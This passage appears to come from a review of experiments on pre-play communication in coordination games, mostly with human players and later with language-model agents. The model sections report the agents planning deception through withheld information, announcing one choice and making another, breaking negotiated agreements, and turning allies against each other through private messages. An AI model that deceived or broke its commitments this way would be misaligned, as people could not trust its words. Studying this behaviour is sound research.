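Over-communication can even make talk seem to fix a coordination failure when little true information has passed. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz studied a market in which only the seller knew the quality of an asset, and interests diverged so far that theory predicts no trade with or without talk. According to Blume and colleagues, trade did rise when sellers could talk, but mainly because gullible buyers believed inflated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth. An experimenter who counted only completed trades would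 conclude that talk had supplied information the parties lacked.

Messages can also suggest more conflict than the payoffs contain. Some participants in *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?* gave poor information even when doing so earned them nothing, and they tended to show envious or antisocial traits in another game. Envy, though, is arguably a conflict that the payoffs left out.

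### When players hide what giving way would cost them

Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, added private information to battle of the sexes. Each player earned £1 for meeting at their own favourite and nothing for failing to meet. Meeting at the other player's favourite earned them either 65p, with probability 60%, or 90p, and each player knew only their own figure. Total earnings were therefore highest when a player with 90p gave way to a partner with 65p. At the University of York, 144 students played 20 rounds with changing partners. In a third of the groups nobody could talk, in a third one player reported a figure before play, and in a third both did.

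When only one player reports, standard theory predicts that the reports will not affect play. A player with 90p who admits it and gives way earns 90p, but could earn £1 by claiming 65p and being believed. When both report, there can be an equilibrium in which both are honest. The player who reported 90p gives way if the reports differ, and the players guess if the reports are the same. A player with 90p who claims 65p gains if the partner reports 90p, but misses a certain meeting if the partner reports 65p. At these payoffs, a player with 90p earns 72.9p on average by being honest, only slightly more than the 72.7p from lying.

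Players' reports were true 81% of the time when one player spoke and 78% when both did. Pairs met in 52% of rounds without talk, 63% with two-way talk and 69% with one-way talk, and average earnings followed the same order. Players earned modestly more with one-way talk than with two-way talk (p = 0.078 over all 20 rounds and 0.037 over the last 10). Two-way talk probably did worse because two honest players report the same figure 52% of the time, which gives neither a reason to give way.

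One-way reports were therefore useful, even though the conflict of interest in this game should have made them worthless. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people dislike lying, and here a dislike worth more than 10p would be enough to keep a sender honest. But players' lies fit the payoffs poorly. When only one player spoke, those with 65p misreported almost as often as those with 90p (18% against 21%), even though a listener who believed them would have expected them to give way, at a cost of 35p. A false report was thus weak evidence that the speaker stood to gain from it.

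## What one-way and two-way messages do in games whose structure is known

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows in advance whether the players' interests conflict, which makes such games useful for calibrating the communication test. In most of these experiments, participants play for small sums against changing, anonymous partners, and each message names one of the two actions.

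### Breaking a tie

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran battle of the sexes in 1989 with neither player, one player or both players able to announce a choice before play. Crawford reports that pairs coordinated 95% of the time when one player could announce, almost always on the outcome that player preferred. They coordinated 55% of the time when both announced at once, and 63% when there were several rounds of announcements. For a single round of mutual announcements, Farrell's model predicts 49%, which is closer to the observed rate than the level-*k* model's 72%.

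Surveys give different figures for how often pairs coordinated without communication. Crawford gives 41% and cites three papers by the same team. Agranov's survey gives 48% and cites only the 1989 paper, so the two figures may come from different sessions, and 48% is more likely to be the 1989 baseline. The choice of baseline matters more when the effect of communication is small. Agranov measures this effect as the rise in the coordination rate divided by the share of pairs that failed to coordinate without communication. By this measure, the effect of one-way messages is 90% with the 48% baseline and 92% with the 41% baseline. The effect of two-way messages is 13% with the 48% baseline and 24% with the 41% baseline, so the lower baseline nearly doubles it.

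Crawford attributes the difference between one-way and two-way messages to the need to break symmetry. When only one player sends a message, it settles who gets to choose, but when both do, they can insist on different outcomes.

The gains from one-way communication also tend to go to the speaker. Agranov's survey describes an experiment by Feldhaus and Stauf in which groups of three needed one volunteer for a costly task, and one member could first say whether they would do it. Most speakers said they would not, someone else usually volunteered, and all of the gain from communication went to the speaker.

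### Reassuring a partner

In the stag hunt, both players want the same outcome. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, used a version in which hunting rabbits paid 800 whatever the partner did, while hunting stag paid 1,000 if both players did it and nothing otherwise. A player should therefore hunt stag only if the partner is at least 80% likely to do so. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs hunted stag when neither player could send a message, 53% did when one player could, and 90% did when both could.

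Crawford attributes the difference between one-way and two-way messages to reassurance. If only Artemis sends a message, Calliope learns what Artemis plans, but Artemis has to guess whether Calliope found it convincing. If both send messages, each has heard the other commit to the risky choice. This fits the ranking Ellingsen and Östling's model usually gives.

Later experiments make this ranking look much less certain. In *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024), 136 people recruited online in the United States played 15 rounds with changing partners. In one of the two games, both players gained equally from hunting stag. Over the last five rounds of that game, both players hunted stag in 20% of pairs without messages, 90% with one-way messages and 51% with two-way messages.

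The messages show why pairs coordinated on stag less often when both players could speak. When one player spoke, 92% of messages proposed stag. When both spoke, both proposed it in only 62% of pairs, and players hunted stag only if they had seen two such messages. If partners chose their messages independently, each proposed stag about 79% of the time, so individuals were more hesitant when both could speak, and one hesitant player was enough to prevent coordination on stag. A second message can reassure players, but it also adds another chance that they will be discouraged.

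In 1992, Cooper and colleagues also tested games that offered a cooperative strategy. In those games, one-way communication increased efficient play, but two-way communication did not always reduce coordination failures. Estimates for one-way communication also vary. In the 800-and-1,000 game with one speaker, 65% of pairs hunted stag during the first 11 rounds, but the rate later fell to 53%. When Charness repeated the game in Barcelona with the same payoffs and paper slips, 72% of pairs hunted stag.

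That largely explains why the surveys disagree about how well two-way talk works. Crawford, writing in 1998, had little more than the Cooper data and concluded that reassurance requires two-way messages. Agranov's survey also covers later experiments, and finds one-way messages highly effective and two-way messages more variable. It seems safest to expect some kind of talk to help in a stag hunt, without assuming whether one-way or two-way messages will help more.

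### Testing Aumann's argument

The 800-and-1,000 game cannot test Aumann's claim that a promise to hunt stag is worthless, because a player who has decided to hunt rabbits earns 800 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing by lying. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, therefore compared it with a game in which hunting rabbits paid 900 if the partner hunted stag and 700 if the partner also hunted rabbits. In that game every player, including one who plans to hunt rabbits, wants the partner to hunt stag.

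According to Charness's summary, when both players spoke, they announced stag 81% of the time in Aumann's kind of game, which rewarded lying, and 85% in the original, which did not. But they hunted stag only 42% of the time in Aumann's game, compared with 77% in the original. When both had announced stag, a player followed through 50% of the time in Aumann's game and 96% in the original. Players in Aumann's game were right to be wary of the announcements, because against a partner who keeps the promise half the time, hunting stag earns 500 on average and hunting rabbits earns 800.

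Talk still helped, since without it players hunted stag only 19% of the time. The games also differ in a second way, although Crawford describes them as differing only in whether players care about their partner's choice. With the new payoffs, players must be 87.5% confident that their partner will hunt stag before it is worth hunting stag themselves, up from 80%. In a third game, players had a clear incentive to report truthfully, but they announced stag about half the time and hunted it about 30% of the time, so an incentive to be honest did not produce coordination by itself.

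Charness's experiment, in which only one player in each pair sent a message, gave strong evidence against Aumann's view. After a message announcing stag, the sender and the receiver each hunted stag 94% of the time, and both did in 89.5% of cases. Including the few pairs whose sender announced rabbits, 86% of pairs hunted stag, compared with 16% without messages. Charness ran three versions of the game, in which a player needed to be 67%, 86% or 87.5% sure that the partner would hunt stag for it to be worth doing the same. With messages, the success rates were 84%, 88% and 86% respectively, so the extra risk in Clark, Kay and Sefton's second game probably does not explain their result.

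Charness also tried their payoffs with a single speaker. The speakers announced stag in all 120 messages, so, as Aumann said, listeners could not use the messages to tell reliable partners from unreliable ones. Both players still hunted stag in 84% of pairs. The messages seem to have worked by giving both players the same expectation. Charness offers several possible reasons for the better result in Barcelona, including the number of speakers, the paper slips and the participants, but does not choose between them. Agranov's comparison within a single pool of participants suggests that the number of speakers was at least part of the reason.

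#### Deciding before speaking

Farrell had suggested that Aumann's criticism would apply if players chose their move before their message. Charness tested this by having senders fill in their decision sheet before they received a message slip, and telling everyone about this order. The share of pairs hunting stag dropped to 38%. Senders still announced stag 82% of the time, but only 57% of those who did so had chosen it. In that version, a listener needed to be 86% confident that the sender had chosen stag before hunting stag became the better choice. In two of the six-person groups almost everyone hunted stag, in two almost everyone soon hunted rabbits, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

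In Charness's data, 63% of senders who chose rabbits announced stag when the message came first (19 of 30), and 66% did so when the decision came first (63 of 95), so rabbit hunters were about equally willing to lie in either order. But they made up 9% of senders when the message came first and 53% when the decision came first. Announcing stag first therefore seems to have led people to hunt it, perhaps because they expected the listener to believe them.

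The most cautious statistical test, which treats each group of six as one observation, finds a difference between the reversed order and the usual one (*p* = 0.05) but not between the reversed order and silence. Anyone using talk to diagnose a coordination failure should therefore check whether the parties had already settled on their actions when they spoke. If they had, the messages may do little even when doubt alone caused the breakdown.

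### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, had students in Pittsburgh play ten rounds each of a stag hunt, a game of chicken and a prisoner's dilemma. From the second round on, one randomly chosen member of each pair could announce an action. In their stag hunt, where a player who planned to hunt rabbit had nothing to gain from lying, these announcements raised the share of pairs making the same choice from 51% to 84%.

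In chicken, each country earned 70 if neither mobilised and 40 if both did. If only one mobilised, it earned 80 and the other earned 50. The theories described earlier all predict that with one speaker, exactly one country mobilises. That happened in 53.2% of pairs with talk and 47.5% without, a statistically significant difference, but both rates are far below the predicted 100%.

Senders threatened to mobilise in 41% of messages but carried out only 43% of these threats. Listeners who received a threat refrained just 30% of the time. Because the threats were so unreliable, refraining would have earned these listeners about as much on average as mobilising (61.4 against 62.7). Listeners who received a promise of restraint refrained 62% of the time, although they could expect slightly more by mobilising. Players seem to have answered friendly messages with friendly actions and threats with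 defiance, which is the opposite of what either equilibrium requires.

A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, yet talk raised cooperation from 22% to 40% in the Pittsburgh experiment. Two thirds of senders promised to cooperate, and about half of them kept the promise. Listeners cooperated 50% of the time after a promise and 16% of the time after an announced defection. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated in only 10% of their choices despite many promises. Defecting was more profitable there, earning an extra 30 points against a cooperator and 60 against a defector, compared with 10 and 30 in Pittsburgh. Charness also ran no prisoner's dilemma without messages, so his results don't show how much talk changed cooperation.

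This is a false positive for the diagnostic test, because talk improved matters with the Pittsburgh payoffs even though only conflicting interests stood in the way of cooperation. A calculation by Duffy and Feltovich helps to tell such an improvement from better coordination. In the stag hunt with talk, 83.5% of individual choices were stag. If partners had chosen independently, 72% of pairs would have matched, but 84% did. Without talk, the share of matching pairs was no higher than independent choice would give. Talk had linked the partners' choices, as information about each other should, rather than only making everyone bolder. In chicken, the same calculation gives 49% expected and 53% observed, a much weaker link.

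### When only one player gains

Agranov's second game kept the total payoff from the stag hunt the same but split it 7 and 11 instead of 9 each. The player who earned 7 could have had the same amount by playing safe, so strictly, mutual safe play is no longer a breakdown that hurts everyone. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 2% of the time without talk, 27% with one speaker and 28% with two.

With one speaker, both players did what the message proposed in at least 80% of cases, so disbelief does not explain why talk did so little. But speakers proposed the efficient outcome much less often, in 48% of messages from the player with nothing to gain and only 38% from the player who stood to gain. Agranov thinks the players cared about the inequality. It's a little surprising that the players who stood to gain were more reluctant to propose the efficient outcome, and the samples are small (about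 20 people in each arm). Still, the result shows that conflict can make a channel less effective by changing what people propose, which an experimenter will miss by checking only whether listeners follow the messages.

### How much an effect of a given size reveals

The table gives these results on Agranov's scale, the share of the gap that talk closed, but the outcomes measured differ. The figures for Clark, Kay and Sefton and for the prisoner's dilemma are based on individual choices, those for Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt on pairs who made the same choice, and those in the remaining stag hunt rows on pairs who both hunted stag.

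| Game and study | No talk | One speaker | Two speakers | Gap closed by one speaker | Gap closed by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 90% | 53% | 90% |
| Stag hunt, Charness, message first | 16% | 86% | – | 83% | – |
| Stag hunt, Charness, decision first | 13% | 38% | – | 29% | – |
| Stag hunt with a reason to lie, Clark, Kay and Sefton | 19% | – | 42% | – | 28% |
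| Stag hunt, Duffy and Feltovich | 51% | 84% | – | 67% | – |
| Stag hunt, equal gains, Agranov | 20% | 90% | 51% | 88% | 39% |
| Stag hunt, one player gains, Agranov | 2% | 27% | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Battle of the sexes, Cooper and colleagues, 1989 | 48% | 95% | 55% | 90% | 13% |
| Chicken, Duffy and Feltovich | 47.5% | 53.2% | – | 11% | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Duffy and Feltovich | 22% | 40% | – | 23% | – |

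Talk closed more than half of the gap only in games where the players lacked reassurance or a way to break a tie. In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma it closed less than a quarter. A large effect is therefore fairly good evidence that the parties did not face a prisoner's dilemma, at least when they can only pick messages from a menu. (Free conversation does more in such games.)

A small effect is much harder to interpret. Talk closed 23% of the gap in the prisoner's dilemma, 28% in Clark, Kay and Sefton's stag hunt, and 29% in Charness's reversed order. In the last two, the players would have liked to hunt stag together if they could have trusted each other. If talk closed a quarter of the gap in a new setting, an experimenter could not tell from this number whether the parties had conflicting interests or had failed to reassure each other.

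It helps to test both one-way and two-way messages. If pairs coordinate far more often when only one player can send a message, the players may prefer different outcomes, although one-way messages also had a smaller advantage in Agranov's game with equal gains, where there was no such disagreement. The next thing to check is whose preferred outcome the pairs reach. In battle of the sexes, it was nearly always the sender's.

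### Language models in a four-player stag hunt

Experiments with language models cover fewer games. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four different models in a stag hunt where each gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. If any hunt rabbits instead, they get 3 points and the stag hunters get nothing. Stag is the better choice if the chance that all three partners hunt it is above 30%, which corresponds to about 67% for each partner. Many of the human experiments required more confidence than that.

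Without communication, a mixed group of four models cooperated 0% of the time. Groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, cooperated 52.2% of the time, presumably because similar models can predict each other more easily. When each agent could broadcast one word before acting, cooperation rose to 96.7% in the mixed group and 100% in the paired groups. Agents soon settled on the obvious word, "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds.

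The figure for the mixed group is in some doubt. The latest version of the paper gives 96.7%, but the abstract of the conference version, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), gives 48.3% for what appears to be the same comparison. These figures match 29 out of 30 and 29 out of 60, so the difference most likely comes from what the rate was divided by, not from how the agents behaved. For example, each round with talk has a message stage and an action stage, and counting both as opportunities to cooperate would halve the rate. This explanation is a guess from the arithmetic. A later experiment fits the higher figure better. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran the same game with the same four models, and all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds when every agent could hear all the others.

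Even 48.3% would be a large effect from a baseline of zero, and judging by the human evidence, it would suggest that the models had been unsure of each other. But some of the improvement may come from the prompt for the message stage, which told each agent to send something that would "help you coordinate with others". The agents without a channel received no such encouragement.

There seems to be no published comparison of one-way and two-way messages between language models. El Mir and colleagues come nearest, by varying who could hear whom. In one arrangement everyone heard everyone, in another each agent heard two neighbours, and in a third a hub agent heard all the others, who heard only the hub. When the agents knew about these limits, all four hunted stag in 70% of rounds when everyone heard everyone, 5% with two neighbours and 0% with a hub. When the experimenters applied the same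 limits without mentioning them, the rates were 100%, 100% and 80%.

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents failed because they reasoned about what they could not hear, not because they lacked the information. That is plausible, but the prompts differed in other ways. Agents who knew about the limits were also told to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was "safe to cooperate", which comes close to inviting doubt. Agents who did not know about the limits were never told how many players there were and could not see what the hidden players had done in earlier rounds. Even when everyone could hear everyone, the rate was 70% with one prompt and 100% with the other. That 30-point difference from wording alone is larger than several of the human effects in the table.

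The group result also doesn't show how much the models differed. With two neighbours and a warning about that arrangement, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but Mixtral only 7% and DeepSeek 8%. Since the hunt needs all four, the two cautious models determined the outcome. Even with every message visible and nobody instructed to deceive, individual stag choices fell from 98% in the first round to 85% in the fifth, whereas the pairs in Charness's experiment stayed about as successful throughout.

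All four models in these groups (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) date from 2024 and are well behind current systems. Madmoun and Lahlou tested GPT-4o and o1-preview in a game about contributing to a common pot, but not in the stag hunt. El Mir and colleagues repeated their experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of some of the original models. Groups whose members heard only two neighbours, and did not know it, still hunted stag together in 96% to 100% of rounds.

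GPT-4o was less trusting in groups where the experimenters had planted a deceiver. It chose rabbits in the first round in 8 of 13 trials in one set of groups and 4 of 14 in another, although the deceiver had so far only announced stag, like everybody else. In one of these trials, one reason GPT-4o gave for its doubts was that the players had not all capitalised "stag" the same way.

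## Choosing between fixed signals and free conversation

In nearly all the human experiments described so far, players could send only the name of an action or a number. These messages convey intentions and little else, but the experimenter can analyse them by counting. Outside the laboratory, people and AI agents talk in sentences, which can also contain promises, arguments or threats, in a tone that can be eager or grudging. Agranov describes this as a trade-off, since free-form messages are richer and more natural than menus but harder to analyse. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, most experiments on private information also restrict messages, letting senders do little more than name the hidden number.

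The choice also affects the diagnosis. Several experimenters have tried both kinds of message in the same game, and free conversation did better than a fixed signal each time, though for quite different reasons.

### What people add when they can say anything

A message that only names an action doesn't show how strongly the sender wants it followed. Wang and Houser (2019), in *Demanding or deferring*, call this strength attitude. They studied a game in which two players gain equally from matching on any option. An earlier version of the paper, Wang and Houser (2015), describes sessions in the United States and China. Free-form messages contained intentions and attitudes, listeners responded to both, and attitude improved coordination. Agranov adds the most important result for designing a test, which is that a menu with two parts, an intention and an attitude, worked as well as free conversation,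 while a menu with one part did not.

Attitude can help players match even when they don't care which option they match on, because it can break ties. Suppose each player announces one of two equally good options at random. The announcements agree half the time. When they disagree, the players guess, and half the guesses succeed, so they match 75% of the time. If each player also says either "I insist" or "I don't mind" at random, and both follow the more insistent one, this settles half the disagreements. The players still guess on the rest, and the match rate rises to 87.5%.

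How strongly players prefer an outcome matters more in battle of the sexes, where one of them has to give way. In *The effects of pre-play communication in a coordination game with incomplete information*, Hu, Kagel and colleagues (2020) gave each player private information about how much they preferred their own favourite outcome. When two players sent different messages, they generally coordinated on the favourite of whoever had sent the higher one. Messages also became more informative as the loss from failing to coordinate grew, presumably because two players who both exaggerate are likely to fail. According to Agranov, players exaggerated in both restricted messages and free conversation, but free conversation worked much better, raising coordination to 85% and almost doubling payoffs.

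In *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (2015), Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy studied groups of three in which everyone benefited if at least two members contributed. Each member knew only their own cost of contributing. Before deciding, groups exchanged yes-or-no messages or numbers, or chatted freely. Only the groups that chatted freely made significant gains.

Yes-or-no messages are poorly suited to choosing two volunteers from a group of three. If all three members are equally likely to say yes, exactly two do so at most 4/9 of the time, and the rest of the time the group has too few volunteers or too many. Numerical messages could in principle rank the members by cost, but a member who overstates the cost may leave the others to contribute. Palfrey and his co-authors also calculated the largest gain theoretically possible with each kind of channel, and the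 groups that chatted reached the maximum for theirs. This calculation is worth doing before running an experiment, because a null result is hard to learn from if the channel could never have helped much.

Free conversation can also help where one player is tempted to exploit the other. In the trust game in *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), player A could opt out, leaving both players with $5, or opt in and let B decide. B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die, which gave B $10 and gave A $12 five times in six. Before A decided, some B players could write A any message they liked, while others could send only a blank sheet or one reading "I promise to choose Roll".

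| | No message | Ready-made promise | Free-form message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A opted in | 56% | 52% | 74% |
| B rolled | 44% | 58% | 67% |
| Both | 25% | 29% | 50% |

The ready-made promise had little effect on the joint outcome. When it was available, B players rolled somewhat more often, but A players were no more willing to opt in. A promise in the sender's own words may have changed what the sender wanted to do as well as what the listener expected, which is a different mechanism from passing on a plan.

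The comparison is flawed, however, because only the instructions for the ready-made promise stated that it was not binding. For free-form messages, the experimenters usually made this clear when someone asked. Charness and Dufwenberg added the line to prevent misunderstanding, but it may also have discouraged A players from trusting the promise. The gap between 29% and 50% is only about two standard errors, and the free-form data came from an earlier study. An experimenter comparing the two formats should run them side by side, with the same wording about whether messages are binding.

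### Running both formats

Running the same game with silence, with a bare signal and with free conversation can help narrow down why coordination broke down. If the bare signal closes most of the gap between silence and free conversation, the players were probably missing information about each other's intentions, since the signal supplied little else. A smaller improvement doesn't support this inference, because action names alone raised cooperation from 22% to 40% in the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma, where players gain from defecting even when they know each other's intentions.

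If free conversation works but fixed signals don't, the cause of the breakdown is still unknown. All four experiments above fit this pattern to some degree, but the players faced different obstacles.

| Experiment | Obstacle | Fixed messages | Free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Houser | No way to settle on one of several equally good options | Weaker than chat with one part, as good as chat with two | Improved coordination |
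| Hu and colleagues | Opposed preferences of unknown strength | Helped | Helped much more, with 85% coordination |
| Palfrey and colleagues | Private costs, and a wish for others to pay | No significant gain | Gain as large as theory allows |
| Charness and Dufwenberg | One player profits from letting the other down | Almost no gain | Joint cooperation doubled |

Players had identical interests in Wang and Houser's game and sharply opposed interests in Charness and Dufwenberg's. In both, chat succeeded where a bare signal failed, so an experimenter could not use that result alone to tell the games apart.

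Experimenters should add to the menu of signals one piece at a time, as Wang and Houser did, until it works as well as free conversation. If letting players express an attitude is enough, they lacked a tie-breaker. If they need to report a cost, they lacked each other's private information. If no menu works as well, the wording, the arguments or the back-and-forth must matter, and the experimenter has to read the transcripts.

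Experiments that compare only a fixed menu of messages with open chat change both what players can express and whether they can reply to each other. Feltovich and Gürdal separated these two features in a game where two senders compete for one receiver. Senders could send a single number or a single free-form text, or the receiver could chat with each of them individually. Moving from number to text changes what a sender can express, and moving from text to chat lets the receiver ask questions. In a game between a manager and two agents who disagree, Brandts and Cooper (2025) also vary whether the manager or the agents choose the actions, as well as whether the players have no communication, structured messages or chat.

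### Setting up the channel for language models

Studies of language-model agents have varied how much the agents can say to each other. Madmoun and Lahlou allowed one word, which leaves little room for argument or tone, and Lorè and colleagues allowed one sentence. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allowed freer conversation. In its four-player conquest game, loosely based on the board game Risk, any two players could negotiate in private for up to eight messages.

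*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared several ways for language models to exchange messages and found that structured communication often impaired coordination, especially among agents with selfish personalities. In the human experiments above, a menu of messages at worst had very little effect. If a bare signal fails between language models, they may handle that format badly, so the experimenter should let them send a sentence before blaming the payoffs.

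Longer exchanges have a different weakness because models agree very easily. In the conquest game, agents built from a mixture of models closed a deal in 94% of their negotiations but kept only about 70% of the agreements they made, so counting agreements would make coordination look much better than it was. Removing one agent's ability to negotiate lowered its win rate from 22.2% to 12.3%. Because only one player can win, this drop shows what an agent loses against rivals who can still talk, but not whether talking made the players as a group better off.

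Experimenters also need to control the order of messages. Software usually calls one model after another, so the second agent may see the first agent's message before writing its own. In battle of the sexes, that would turn two-way talk into something close to one-way talk, and the human results were 55% for two-way talk and 95% for one-way talk. Lorè and colleagues held back the first message until the second was ready, then showed both before anyone acted. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had five agents announce their plans publicly in a fixed order, each after reading the earlier announcements. Each announcement usefully combined a stated action, which software can count, with a sentence of free text.

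Private channels allow an agent to tell different partners different things. In one game that O'Neill and colleagues describe, Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. A public channel would have made that difficult. An experimenter should therefore use the same kind of channel as the system being diagnosed, since a breakdown caused by conflicting private promises may disappear if every message is public.

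Agents also need a clear rule about silence. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) describes a resource-gathering simulation with free-form talk in which GPT-5.4 agents carried out planned deception mostly by withholding information. Between 61% and 93% of the rounds in which they planned to deceive contained no deceptive message. A protocol that forces every agent to announce an action removes this option and leaves lying as the only way to mislead. The same model can therefore seem much more honest in one format than in the other.

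### When models read the same announcement differently

People who share a language mostly agree on what "I'll hunt stag" means, but models trained alike may have much more in common. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when no messages are exchanged, agents from one model family coordinate substantially better because their outputs vary less. Copies of one model can therefore coordinate well before they exchange any messages, and outsiders may not understand any code the copies invent.

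Agents can also assume a shared convention that doesn't exist. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), players could secure a reward of 5 by removing a wall. Instead, the agents relied on an arbitrary convention that their partners did not share, and scored well below 5. Among smaller models such as Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini, more reasoning effort was associated with worse coordination, as the models more often imagined a convention. Fixed signals for mixed groups should therefore be words with an ordinary meaning, such as the names of the actions.

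Letting agents talk in ordinary words may still not be enough. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, including groups with one or two agents of a different model, and let them play for ten rounds. The clearest mismatch came in the diner's dilemma, where the group splits a restaurant bill equally. Each diner earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, whatever the others order, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma for five.

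When one Llama agent announced first among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 on average and its partners earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the figures were 0.02 and 2.62. These averages exactly match what the agents would earn if the partners always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one 31% of the time with GPT agents and 52% with Claude agents. The gap between Llama and its partners lasted from the first round through the tenth. When Llama spoke last, after hearing all four partners, it earned even less, 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

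Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. Two other results suggest that explanation is too simple. When five Llama agents played together, they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one almost every time, so they neither kept to their own announcements nor followed each other's. And when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85. The data do support the narrower claim that the same announcement can lead to very different behaviour depending on which agent receives it.

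At first, Claude and GPT both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully, and they still earned 2 each. They had come to understand each other's messages, but their interests still conflicted.

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Shi and colleagues found only small payoff gaps between agents in this game, but those gaps are the wrong measure because one agent's low effort hurts the whole group. Five Claude agents announced honestly and each earned the maximum of 5 in every round. When one GPT agent played with four Claude agents, it earned 3.79 when it spoke first and 4.76 when it spoke last. When two GPT agents played with three Claude agents, coordination broke down severely, but there was almost no payoff gap because every agent earned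 about 0.5 or 0.6.

None of these groups played without announcements, so the experiment cannot show how much talk helped or hurt them. It does show that a result from identical agents may not carry over to a mixed group, so the communication test should use the mixture that failed. Telling every agent in the prompt what an announcement commits it to might reduce the mismatch, but Shi and colleagues leave that for future work.

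## Control conditions for the effect of talk itself

Besides gaining information, players who can exchange messages have some contact with each other, spend longer on the problem before acting, and may begin to feel like members of a group. A language model with a channel also reads a longer prompt and usually writes a sentence before it chooses. Any of these extras could change the outcome, so a difference between a talking arm and a silent arm doesn't show that the content of the messages mattered. Control arms give players some of the extras and withhold the rest.

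| Control | What players still get | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of equal length | Time to think about the game | Contact and messages |
| Chat on an unrelated topic | Contact and a shared activity | Any talk about the game |
| Free chat with the game forbidden | Contact and a personal impression of the partner | Open plans, promises and threats |
| Placebo text | Extra words before the decision | Relevant content |
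| Message attributed to the wrong sender | Relevant content in the usual form | The link between the message and the partner's own plans |

### Ten minutes on another subject

Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma*, had groups of eight play one round of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Cooperating cost a member $8 and gave each of the other seven $1.50, so everyone earned $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

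*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) reports an experiment with four arms. Groups that could not communicate cooperated 30% of the time, and groups that spent ten minutes estimating how many people in Eugene, Oregon, were at various income levels cooperated 32% of the time. Groups that discussed the game cooperated 72% of the time, and groups that discussed it and then went round the table stating their commitments cooperated 71% of the time. The irrelevant discussion was as long as the average time the last two kinds of group spent on the game.

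Contact therefore accounts for about 2 of the 42 points between silence and discussion. The round of commitments added nothing, probably because every member promised to cooperate, which Dawes points out is the sensible thing to say whatever one intends to do.

The design has two gaps. First, estimating income levels is a rather impersonal way to get to know somebody, and Dawes concludes only that this much acquaintance made no difference. Second, the discussion groups had ten minutes to think about the game, which the groups that chatted about incomes spent thinking about incomes. Dawes regards understanding the dilemma as one of two things that lead people to cooperate, so a useful fifth arm would have given silent participants the payoffs and ten minutes to study them.

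Two follow-up experiments suggest that thinking, or something like it, mattered a good deal. Participants could not talk to each other, but the experimenter read some of them a 938-word sermon on group benefit, exploitation, ethics and whales. Those who heard it cooperated about as often as the earlier discussion groups. The sermon gave no information about what other members would do, so the effect of discussion may not have depended on members learning each other's plans. Dawes acknowledges that the sermon mixed logic, emotional appeal and pressure to please the experimenter, and it may well have changed what people wanted.

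A small effect of irrelevant chat is also hard to rule out. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% by the usual standards takes about 360 independent choices in each arm, and members of a group that has been talking don't choose independently.

Participants in the silent arm also have to stay silent during breaks. In a 1962 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, participants talked during a break between two long sessions and cooperated more afterwards. The experimenters wanted to study choices made without communication, so they largely ignored the results from after the break.

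### Forbidding talk about the game

A looser control lets people talk about anything except the game. The best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money and both are paid only if the responder accepts. A refusal is a coordination breakdown because almost any offer, if accepted, would have earned both players something.

Roth compared silence with two minutes of face-to-face conversation, either free or with the game off limits. Schmidt and Zultan report in *Unilateral Face-to-face Communication in Ultimatum Bargaining* that responders refused 33% of offers after silence, 4% after free talk and 6% after restricted talk. Forbidding the topic seemed to make almost no difference. Roth concluded that meeting face to face had changed how much people cared about each other, so strategic talk explained little of the drop in refusals.

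Schmidt and Zultan (2005), in *The Uncontrolled Social Utility Hypothesis Revisited*, repeated the comparison over a video link and doubted this conclusion. Roth observed only how responders reacted to the offers they received, and those offers were better after talk. Schmidt and Zultan therefore had responders in some sessions state in advance which of all the possible offers they would accept.

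| | No talk | Talk, game forbidden | Talk about anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer, share of the total | 34.5% | 45.1% | 46.7% |
| Offers of exactly half | 22% | 37% | 75% |
| Lowest share responders would accept | 36.7% | 24.4% | 46.7% |

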